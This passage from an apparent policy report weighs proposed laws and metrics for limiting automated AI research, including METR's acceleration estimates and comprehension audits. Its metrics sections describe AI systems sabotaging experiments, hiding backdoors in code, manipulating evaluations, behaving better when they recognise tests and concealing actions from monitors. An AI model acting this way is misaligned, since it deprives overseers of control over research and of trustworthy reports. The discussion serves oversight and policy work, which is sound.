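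The bill would also let the Office of Emergency Services limit compute for research, require a minimum share of it for risk reduction, and delay or restrict the internal deployment of models that companies use to automate AI research. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that companies would have to wait before using a new model to train others, and that the office would review the limits every three months. Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but he did not name them.

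Accounts of the bill differ on what the cap would cover. Focal News and White describe a limit on compute for recursive self-improvement, while Newsweek describes a limit on compute for all frontier AI research and development. The difference could determine whether a company has to cut its research. Suppose a company spends 50% of its compute on customers, 45% on research and development, and 5% on reducing risks, and that AI agents design and run a third of the research, using 15% of the company's compute. A 20% cap would require no change if it applied only to self-improvement, but if it applied to all research and development, the company would have to cut that work by more than half, including some experiments that people had designed without AI.

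A cap on self-improvement would also require someone to decide which computations count. The main training run for a new model might use half of a company's research compute. If people designed the run but a model wrote a tenth of the training data, all, a tenth or none of the run could count as self-improvement. A cap on research and development would avoid that question, but it would apply whether or not the work was automated.

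It is also unclear how readily the office could act. Focal News wrote that companies "would face a cap", while Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reported that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. None of these accounts describes an exemption for code assistance or synthetic data. A cap would still be gentler than a ban, because a company could keep using both as long as its total stayed below the limit.

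**The ASSURE Act.** Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would build on SB 53's approach. According to Newsweek, developers would have to assess and address severe threats, including recursive self-improvement, before they used a model internally or released it. State-assigned evaluators would oversee large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to suspend a model's training, use or release.

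The requirement to assess a model before internal use matters most because companies often use a new model for research months before they release it. AB 1's effect on ordinary coding agents would depend on what an assessment of recursive self-improvement involves. Filling out a short form for each new model would take little time, while a full evaluation before every internal trial could delay routine work considerably.

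California State Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed a temporary halt to self-improving AI. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that would impose this halt, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and ensure that companies have emergency shutdown plans.

The term "self-improving AI" raises the same difficulty as the words in Khanna's summary. A temporary measure also has to specify when it ends, as Favaro and Clark advised, because a six-month halt would be a very different law from one lasting until the state approves new safety standards. A moratorium would also overlap with Becker's caps. If the legislature passed both, the state could use the caps to control how quickly companies resumed after the pause.

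Congress could block some of these measures. Newsweek reports that the Great American AI Act draft would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk. Such a standard could affect Becker's monthly reports, but it would not necessarily prevent a state from capping compute.

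### Two proposals for an international agreement

Nonprofit organisations have drafted much stricter rules for governments to adopt together. None of these rules has legal force. Their drafters started from the aim of preventing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and then decided what to leave unrestricted.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, published a proposed international agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the figure in SB 53, and further training of existing models above 10²³. Inspectors would track AI chips to check compliance. Because better methods could produce dangerous models within these limits, the agreement would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify.

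This approach does not need a definition of automated AI research. Inventing a much more efficient way to train frontier models would break the rules, whether a person or an agent did it. An engineer could still use a coding assistant to build a hospital's booking system, because the agreement does not restrict the assistant or the task.

MIRI's draft explicitly preserves ordinary uses of AI. People could keep using current models that are considered safe, and the body running the agreement could make exceptions for fields such as medical technology and self-driving cars. These exceptions protect AI products but do little for the companies that build frontier models. For example, using a model to filter web pages as training data for a larger successor would be pointless if the successor were illegal.

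*A Narrow Path*, a plan published in October 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, would regulate automation. It proposes national prohibitions first, then an international treaty to secure them, to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. One prohibition would cover AI systems that improve other AI systems, which ControlAI wants to stop before improvement can run at machine speed.

The plan distinguishes AI from ordinary software by how developers make each. It applies to "found systems", programs that developers obtain through mathematical optimisation instead of writing them by hand. The prohibition would not cover a fixed-rule alarm that monitors a training run or a traditional program that searches for faster code, even though both help to build better AI.

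That distinction exempts older tools but not most current ones. Hugging Face researchers used a small classifier to select educational web pages and so improve the models trained on them. That classifier is a found system, and so is a coding agent. Read literally, a ban on AI that improves AI would cover both, so whether routine data filtering and code assistance stayed legal would depend on how directly a system had to contribute to the improvement. MIRI's limits would allow the classifier if the models involved were small enough, while ControlAI's wording could cover it regardless of model size.

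### The texts compared

The table groups the texts by what they regulate. Some belong to more than one group. The entries for Khanna's proposal and the December bills are based on summaries and press accounts.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | What it regulates | What follows | Routine uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Capability, through thresholds that companies choose, and reportable events | Published framework, reports on internal use and incidents | Not restricted |
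| Code of practice (EU) | In force, voluntary | Capability, including the ability to automate AI research | Risk assessment and a decision on whether to proceed | Companies describe them but may continue |
| S. 4656 | In Senate committee | Reportable event | Report within seven days, then notice to Congress | No express exemption, but reports cover only new and materially concerning behaviour |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Introduced in the House | Capability, and the activity of using AI to build a model | Federal tests and disclosure on request | Included in disclosure |
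| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Capability, through catastrophic risk | Safety frameworks, audits and assessments | Not named in its definition of risk |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees | Capability, through catastrophic risk | Frameworks that cover internal use, audits and assessments | Not named in its definition of risk |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Announced, known from a summary | Activity of models that recursively self-improve | Ban until safeguards exist and an agency approves | No exemption reported |
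| SB 27 (Becker) | Introduced December 7 | Use of compute, and internal deployment | Monthly reports, possible caps and delays | Allowed within any cap |
| AB 1 (Bauer-Kahan) | Introduced December 7 | Capability, including recursive self-improvement | Assessment before internal use, possible emergency orders | No exemption reported |
| McNerney's pause | Proposed December 7 | Activity | Temporary moratorium | Depends on the meaning of "self-improving" |
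| MIRI's agreement | Proposal by a nonprofit | Use of compute, and research activity by people or AI | International prohibitions and inspections | Current safe applications may continue |
| *A Narrow Path* (ControlAI) | Proposal by a nonprofit | Activity of AI systems that improve other AI | Prohibition | Handwritten software is outside it, but many current AI tools may not be |

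## How can the degree of automation be measured?

Legislators who want to cap, slow or monitor automated AI research need a way to measure how much of it is happening. Researchers use capability tests, records of staff time and spending, estimates of how fast AI is improving, and checks on human oversight, because no single figure shows the degree of automation.

Each of these measures is incomplete. A capability test shows what a model can do, but not whether a company uses it that way. Time and spending records describe how a company works, but they change for many reasons besides automation. The speed of progress matters to governments that need time to prepare, but it is hard to tell how much of that progress comes from AI. Checks on oversight show whether people still understand and control the research, but a company could fail them with fairly little automation.

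### Fourteen metrics

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics that cover all of these areas. They advise using several together, so that one can make up for another's weaknesses.

| Metric | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | How well AI writes code, replicates papers or picks ideas | The training data may include the test problems |
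| AI compared with people and mixed teams | Who does best on the same tasks | The result depends on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
| Oversight red-teaming | How often monitoring catches an AI system told to sabotage research | A test environment may be easier to monitor than the real one |
| Misalignment tests | How often AI cheats, deceives or sabotages | Models may recognise the test and behave better |
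| Compute efficiency | How much less compute a given score requires each year | The gain may come from larger training runs |
| Staff views | The speed-ups that researchers report | People estimate their own productivity badly |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Staff may play down AI's part |
| Researcher time | Hours spent on each activity | Software misses thinking away from the screen |
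| Defects in AI output | The share of AI's work with faults, by level of review | Faults that nobody finds don't count |
| Subversion incidents | AI's attempts to undermine real research | A company that monitors less finds fewer |
| Headcount and performance | The number, seniority and output of researchers | A company may keep hiring while AI takes over tasks |
| Compute use | The split among training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Companies may define the categories differently |
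| Capital share | Compute as a share of research spending | Chip prices affect it |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without approval | Staff may grant exceptions easily |

The capital share is the simplest to calculate:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

The share of research spending that goes to compute, called the capital share, should rise as AI takes over work from people, but it can also change for other reasons. Suppose a company spends $4 billion on research compute and $1 billion on staff and everything else, for a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its compute spending for one very large training run, the share rises to 89%, even though AI does no more of the research than before. A fall in chip prices could lower the share and hide real automation.

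Data on how researchers spend their time is more informative but harder to collect. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify the activity on a researcher's screen, such as writing code, reading papers, instructing an agent or checking its output. A large shift from doing research to directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation. But staff may object to the surveillance, and a regulator could compare companies only if they all defined the categories the same way.

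Most of the 14 metrics describe automation that has already happened. They may also change very little when AI takes over the last job that only people could do, such as setting the research direction. By Amdahl's law, that step could speed up research dramatically while barely changing the share of tasks that AI performs.

### Time horizons

The best-known capability measure is METR's "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons, which are shorter because they require greater reliability.

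Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. People complete the tasks so that METR can time them, and each model attempts every task about eight times. METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write this curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k describes how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With an illustrative k of 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 6.75 hours and a third of tasks that take 54 hours.

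*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons grow a little more than threefold a year at the earlier rate and tenfold at the newer one.

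The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long a person would need for them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could really be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours, so people would dispute whether a system had crossed a legal threshold of,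 say, 24 hours.

Even a perfectly accurate time horizon would not measure how much of a company's research AI does. Two companies could use the same model, one for nearly all its experiments and the other only to correct spelling, and the time horizon would be 27 hours in both cases. A 27-hour horizon also does not mean that AI can replace a researcher for 27 hours, because the model fails half of the tasks of that length and somebody has to work out which results to keep.

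Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check, but much research does not. The November update included some tasks requiring judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finish researchers' tasks reflect real use more closely, but they omit the work that researchers keep for themselves.

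### Staff estimates and output

Companies can also ask their researchers how much AI helps. Surveys are cheap and can cover work that benchmarks leave out, such as choosing ideas. METR (2026) called them a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. It considered them flawed mainly because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

A survey can also be too crude to support the conclusion a company draws from it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument, in its February risk report, that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was too small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing response to one question as a negative answer.

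Timing people at work would be more objective, but it has become difficult. METR lost participants who refused to work without AI, and it could not reliably measure how long developers spent on each task when they ran several agents at once.

Another approach is to calculate productivity from output. In July, METR (2026) considered what an eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic would imply for research as a whole. In a common economic model, if coding used to take up a share β of researchers' time and code output rises by a factor of M, research output rises by a factor of:

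Mᵝ

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the result is 2.83. Every model METR tried gave a figure above 2. These calculations assume that a new line of code is as valuable as an old one. That is doubtful, since Anthropic itself believes the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain. If useful code had risen only fourfold, the formula would give 2. The true figure could also be higher than 2.83, because the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding.

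### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people tried to measure acceleration at Anthropic directly. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes METR calling its access to Anthropic's data "unprecedented", but Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the team could not freely use Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

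The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the best scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7. Including internal models made a difference, and he argues that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have concluded that the underlying pace had not changed.

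The result also depends on how the data are analysed. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, that gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, those with clear answers, at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate. Progress on less well-defined work could be slower.

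Deciding how much of the acceleration came from AI was harder. METR guessed about 80%, but according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), it had no decisive evidence and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors unrelated to AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It gave little weight to informal Slack polls, in which some staff estimated speed-ups of up to 12 times, because people had answered without much thought.

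If the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would now be about 1.2. AI would then be multiplying the pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2), not by 2. A company could therefore meet a legal test that required a doubling relative to its own past, but fail one that required a doubling relative to what people could achieve today without AI.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe them in general terms. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks among the missing material. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which helps, but it acknowledged that it could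 lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

The assessment is still good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but it is weaker evidence that the pace has exactly doubled, and it does not measure autonomy. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

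### Google DeepMind's report

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

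Google's 88% is the share of code changes that needed a person, which leaves about 12% that were autonomous. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% is the share of code written by Claude. Both could be true of the same company, because a change can need a person even if AI writes every line of it. For example, an engineer might ask for a change, reject the agent's first attempt and approve its second.

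The two companies' speeds may really differ, perhaps because Anthropic has automated more useful work or because Google DeepMind has to wait longer for experiments to finish. But some of the difference could come from how the companies measured progress. Each used its own index, and METR's results for Anthropic ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold depending on the method. A steady trend on Google's index is therefore evidence against a large acceleration, but a modest one could be hard to detect. Google's explanation for Argon's high score also shows why it is useful to separate AI's contribution from that of compute, since a regulator who looked only at the score might have attributed it to automation.

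Another reason to treat the comparison with caution is that an outside organisation with access to internal data assessed Anthropic, while Google DeepMind reported on itself. A similar outside assessment would make Google's findings more convincing, though self-reporting doesn't make them wrong.

### Subversion incidents and comprehension audits

These measures of speed don't show whether people still control the research. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies record every incident in which an AI system tries to undermine real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, hiding a backdoor in production code or manipulating an evaluation. For each incident, the company would note what the AI attempted, which model and task were involved, how much autonomy the AI had, how staff found out and how much damage it could have done. The company would also try to determine whether the AI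 was pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions.

The number of incidents a company reports can mislead because it depends on how hard the company looks for them. A company that improved its monitoring might report twice as many incidents without becoming less safe, while one that stopped looking would report none. Oversight red-teaming, in which a company tells an AI system to attempt sabotage in a realistic test, could help correct for this. If monitoring catches 40% of the test attempts and the company found 20 real incidents in the same period, the true number might be about 50. Even that could be too low, because an AI system trying to avoid detection might hide its actions better than one following instructions to misbehave.

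Comprehension audits, proposed in October 2026, test people instead of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that a company cannot use any of the existing metrics to determine when to stop. For instance, nobody knows what capital share is too high.

In a comprehension audit, independent auditors working inside the company choose an important piece of research, such as a new dataset or a change to how a model learns. They study it and then question the people responsible, much as in the oral examination for a doctorate. Those people have to explain the research without help from AI. No single person has to know everything, but somebody on the team has to understand each key part.

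The required level of understanding depends on the subject. The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how they did the work, and know the main findings well. They do not have to explain why a model behaves as it does if nobody in the field can. If they fall short, they must pause development of that research, and of any release that depends on it, until they fix the problem. After repeated failures, the company would suspend the unit's authority to release its work and withdraw affected releases.

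The evidence that understanding is declining is suggestive but indirect. The proposal cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood its concepts less well and were not much faster on average. It also analyses leading open-source AI projects and finds that people write fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grows, and that the rate is far lower for accounts that run many agents. But a reviewer can understand code without commenting on it, so comment counts are a poor substitute for an audit.

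An advantage of auditing is that the obvious way to cheat, cramming just before an audit, is fairly harmless, because the team still learns how its research works. A company could do more damage by influencing which projects the auditors choose or by hiring lenient auditors. A team could also pass with little idea of what a model would do in an unfamiliar situation, since the standard does not require it to explain the root causes of the model's behaviour. Audits also do not limit speed, so a company with well-informed staff could pass every audit while progress accelerated.

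### Who holds the data

AI companies hold nearly all the data behind these measures. Outsiders can test released models, estimate headcount from sites such as LinkedIn, and roughly estimate compute from public spending figures. But they cannot see how researchers spend their time, what internal agents are allowed to do without approval, or how capable an unreleased model is.

A company may want its figures to show more or less automation depending on who reads them. A high degree of automation may impress investors, and Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met its own research threshold. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation if they feared government intervention. A company could do this without lying outright by classifying the compute used by research agents as testing, asking staff about AI's role in decisions in a way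 that discourages frank answers, or requiring a person to click a button before each agent starts work. It could also withhold its best model from a capability test.

Some of the data are too sensitive to publish. Competitors can tell from compute use how large a company's operation is and where it is investing, and an attacker could learn from a list of subversion incidents where the company is vulnerable. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry. They recommend starting with compute use, capital share, AI's role in high-stakes decisions and subversion incidents. Becker's bill in California would instead have companies publish their compute accounts.

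Outside checks depend on continued access. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Because the assessment was voluntary, METR could only disclose that this had happened. A regulator could do more only with a legal right to the data.

### One company, several answers

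Suppose an invented developer, Larch Labs, reports the following figures for two consecutive years.

| Metric | Last year | This year | How automated it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share of research spending | 75% | 75% | No more than before |
| Number of researchers | 300 | 340 | Less than before |
| Researchers' time spent on their own coding and experiments | 70% | 20% | Much more than before |
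| Researchers' time spent directing and checking AI | 10% | 60% | Much more than before |
| Code changes that needed no person | 1% | 8% | Slightly more than before |
| Speed of progress, compared with last year | 1 | 1.2 | Slightly more than before |
| Comprehension audits passed | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 | Does not measure automation, but oversight is weaker |

Larch's capital share stayed at 75% because its spending on people rose in proportion to its spending on research compute. Last year it spent $3 billion of a $4 billion total on compute, and this year it spent $4.5 billion of $6 billion. It also hired 40 researchers and raised salaries to stop competitors from poaching its researchers. Anyone who looked only at spending and headcount would conclude that AI had replaced nobody.

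The time records show that the researchers used to spend most of the week writing code and running experiments, and now spend most of it managing agents that do both. But progress is only 20% faster, because the agents often have to wait for chips. People are still involved in 92% of code changes, but the audit results suggest that many of these people no longer understand what they are approving.

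A regulator might leave Larch alone for now if its concern is speed, but should probably act if its concern is oversight. If the law instead set a threshold at a capital share of 80%, Larch could adjust its spending to stay below it. Suppose that next year it spends $5.6 billion on research compute and $1.2 billion on everything else, for a capital share of 82%. Larch could reduce that share to 79% by paying its staff an extra $300 million, without changing the work its agents do.

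## Why is a threshold hard to set when progress is gradual?

AI companies are automating research one task at a time. Toner and colleagues found that each new generation of models can take on some tasks that previously needed people. No single handover looks like the obvious place for a law to begin, yet after enough of them a company could be running its research without people. The argument that no handover matters has three steps:

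1. A company that uses AI for one research task, such as filtering web pages, needs no special regulation.
2. If a company needs no special regulation, letting AI do one more task does not change that.
3. Therefore, a company that uses AI for every research task needs no special regulation.

Step 2 seems reasonable for almost any particular task. But accepting it for each of the sixty or so tasks on Epoch AI's list means also accepting step 3, which anyone worried about automated research would reject.

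### The paradox of the heap

Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites paradox, from the Greek word for "heap", and usually credit it to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to create one, so by this reasoning a million grains do not make a heap either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for a sorites argument. The cases must lie along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, neighbouring cases must differ very little, and the word must apply at one end and not at the other. Automated research easily meets the third condition but only partly meets the second, because research tasks are much less alike than grains of wheat in a heap. Writing a test and setting a company's research direction each count as one task, but handing the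 second to an AI system changes far more.

The argument also works in reverse. If fully autonomous research needs regulation, and giving one task back to a person never changes that, then a company that uses AI only to filter web pages needs regulation too. An industry lobbyist and a campaigner for a ban could therefore use the same reasoning to reach opposite conclusions.

In a version known as the "forced march", someone has to classify each case in turn. A regulator who reviewed every new use of AI separately would be in this position. After allowing the thirtieth task, the regulator would have no good reason to refuse the thirty-first.

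Most philosophers who study vagueness think the argument contains a mistake, though they disagree about what it is. Some believe that "heap" has an exact boundary that nobody can discover. Others believe that in borderline cases the word neither definitely applies nor definitely fails to apply. On either view, the argument gives no reason to think that fully autonomous research is harmless. LibreTexts' *Drawing the Line* points out that nobody can draw a precise line between day and night, but 2 p.m. is certainly day and 2 a.m. is certainly night.

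### Vague words and exact numbers in law

The problem becomes practical when a penalty depends on a vague word. Williamson (2016) imagines a local council charging someone with dumping a heap of sand in a public place. If the person denies it was a heap, a large fine could depend on what the word means. Timothy Endicott's *Vagueness in Law* (2000) argues that such uncertainty is a general feature of law and leaves it indeterminate in many cases.

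Legislators can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing a number. Many countries require car tyres to have at least 1.6 millimetres of tread, which is easier to apply than a ban on "worn" tyres. The number is somewhat arbitrary, since a tyre with 1.5 millimetres is almost as safe. A vague standard such as "substantially automated" would let officials and courts adapt the rule to new technology, but companies would not know in advance whether they were complying. That uncertainty is especially serious in criminal law, where American courts can strike down a statute if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids.

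An exact number can also measure the wrong thing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom doubted that precise red lines would help: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. The share of code written by AI is only loosely related to whether people control the research, whereas tread depth is closely related to a tyre's grip.

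### Early lines burden harmless work

Suppose a legislature had decided in 2024 to regulate any company where AI wrote more than half of the new code. That threshold might have seemed far off at the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now all report shares of 75% or more, so the law would apply to all three, even though Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not significantly accelerated. Without a separate test for company size, the law would also apply to any small software firm that relied on coding agents.

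A threshold set early can also lose its authority. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model crossed a company's threshold without apparent harm, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even then. Legislators would also be tempted to raise a threshold, and after several harmless crossings, officials might not take the next one seriously.

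### Late lines leave no time to respond

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) defines AI research as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%, a figure Cotra calls "pretty arbitrary". A law that used this threshold would not apply until a company could keep more than three-quarters of its speed without any technical staff.

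The company would need strong safeguards immediately, but Clymer and colleagues expected that protecting AI software from the most capable attackers would take years of concerted effort. They also warned that a stolen system could keep improving after the theft, in which case regulating the original developer later would not undo the damage.

Serious harm could also occur before AI research is fully automated. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A government that waited for full automation might have no warning of such acceleration. According to Toner and colleagues, an enormous acceleration could happen in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside them.

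### Evidence arrives after the crossing

On November 5, METR published its view that Anthropic's July 15 models might already have crossed the company's threshold. That was almost four months later, about as long as time horizons take to double at the latest rate.

Some of the delay is unavoidable. A single good result could be luck, so analysts need results from several new models, and from enough older ones for comparison, to tell whether the pace has changed. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on a benchmark called WeirdML V2 but had only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived, so it had little chance of detecting a change.

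Secrecy adds to the delay. If a company uses a model internally for six months before release, outsiders who study only public models start at least six months late. A government could shorten this part of the delay by requiring companies to share results from internal models, but it would still have to wait for enough results to show a trend.

### Relabelled work and nominal approval

Companies can also stay below a threshold by describing or organizing the same research differently. Suppose a law applied to AI agents that ran experiments for more than 24 hours without human input. A company could have an employee click a button every 23 hours, or divide a week-long project into seven one-day projects.

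A law that applied only when nobody approved the results would have a similar weakness. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that approval without comprehension is meaningless. It quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. It also cites a scale of AI adoption from Boris Cherny of Anthropic. At the stage Anthropic is approaching, AI starts most of the work and runs hundreds or thousands of agents, while people state what they want and look only at exceptions.

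A company that works this way isn't necessarily trying to evade the law, since no one could read everything a thousand agents write. But its approval records could look the same whether or not its staff understood the research.

### An 18-month law and a 3.6-month doubling

Suppose a law takes 18 months to draft, pass and bring into force. California's SB 53 took about a year from introduction to taking effect. The EU's AI Act took more than five years from the European Commission's proposal, in April 2021, to the start of enforcement for general-purpose models in August 2026. If task length doubles at a steady rate, it grows during the delay by a factor of:

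2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Kinniment and colleagues found that task length doubled about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double five times in 18 months (18 ÷ 3.6), a 32-fold increase (2⁵). The table compares this rate with the seven-month doubling time that METR found in its earlier work.

| Delay | Growth if task length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
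| 6 months | 3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 18 months | 32-fold | 6-fold |
| 24 months | 100-fold | 11-fold |

If the faster trend continued, five doublings would take a 27-hour time horizon to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. If a legislature began drafting a law today with a threshold of 100 hours, models would pass that threshold in about seven months, long before the law took effect.

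Work on a law meant to take effect when models reach a time horizon of 160 hours, or one working month, would have to start when they reach only 5 hours (160 ÷ 32). According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model on METR's test in January 2026, had a time horizon of roughly that length.

The calculation shows how outdated a numerical threshold can become while legislators debate it, but it does not imply that AI would become 32 times as capable or that companies would automate 32 times as much research. METR's tasks mostly have checkable answers, and Epoch AI likewise found that the acceleration it measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies have targeted in training.

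The doubling time could also be wrong. ErnestScribbler found it robust to several changes in the analysis but could not test whether METR had recruited more skilled people to time the harder tasks. That would make those tasks appear shorter than they should and change the trend.

The difference between tests and real work matters even more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's data with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

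A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. Choosing test results over workplace data would therefore move a threshold about as much as the 18-month delay would. Workplace data may understate what AI can do if, for example, staff give agents tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. Still, his comparison is a good reason not to treat METR's trend as a forecast of when companies will automate their research.

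### Observed and expected progress

A duty can begin when progress has happened or when someone expects it. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold requires observed progress. Anthropic's can be met by observed or expected progress. In its amended securities filing of November 10, Anthropic cited its expectations for future models when it stated that it had met the threshold.

A trigger based on observed progress tends to be late, because the response starts only after the progress has been confirmed. If confirming an acceleration takes four months and preparing safeguards takes another two years, the safeguards will be ready 28 months after the acceleration began. However, a regulator with access to the data can check whether the trigger has been met.

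A trigger based on expected progress can come too early or too late, and recent forecasts have been both too low and too high. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Naam argues that well-known forecasts have greatly overestimated AI's ability to do real research tasks.

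Even a good forecaster can be unsure which way to correct a forecast. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours. In November METR reported up to 27 hours, which is close to her original prediction, although the comparison is imperfect because METR used a newer set of tasks. A regulator who tightened a rule in March because of her reassessment might have overreacted.

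The word "expect" also needs a probability and a date. FutureSearch estimated a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its research thresholds before the end of 2027. On that estimate, the duty would begin now if "expect" means at least a one-in-four chance, but not if it means more likely than not. The definition of the event matters too. Cotra observes that when people think powerful AI is only a few years away, changing the definition can double or triple how long they expect it to take.

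The right probability depends on what the duty costs. Suppose that a duty costs C if it turns out to be unnecessary, and that not having it costs D if it turns out to be needed. With a probability p that it will be needed, imposing it is worthwhile if p × D is greater than (1 − p) × C, or:

p > C ÷ (C + D)

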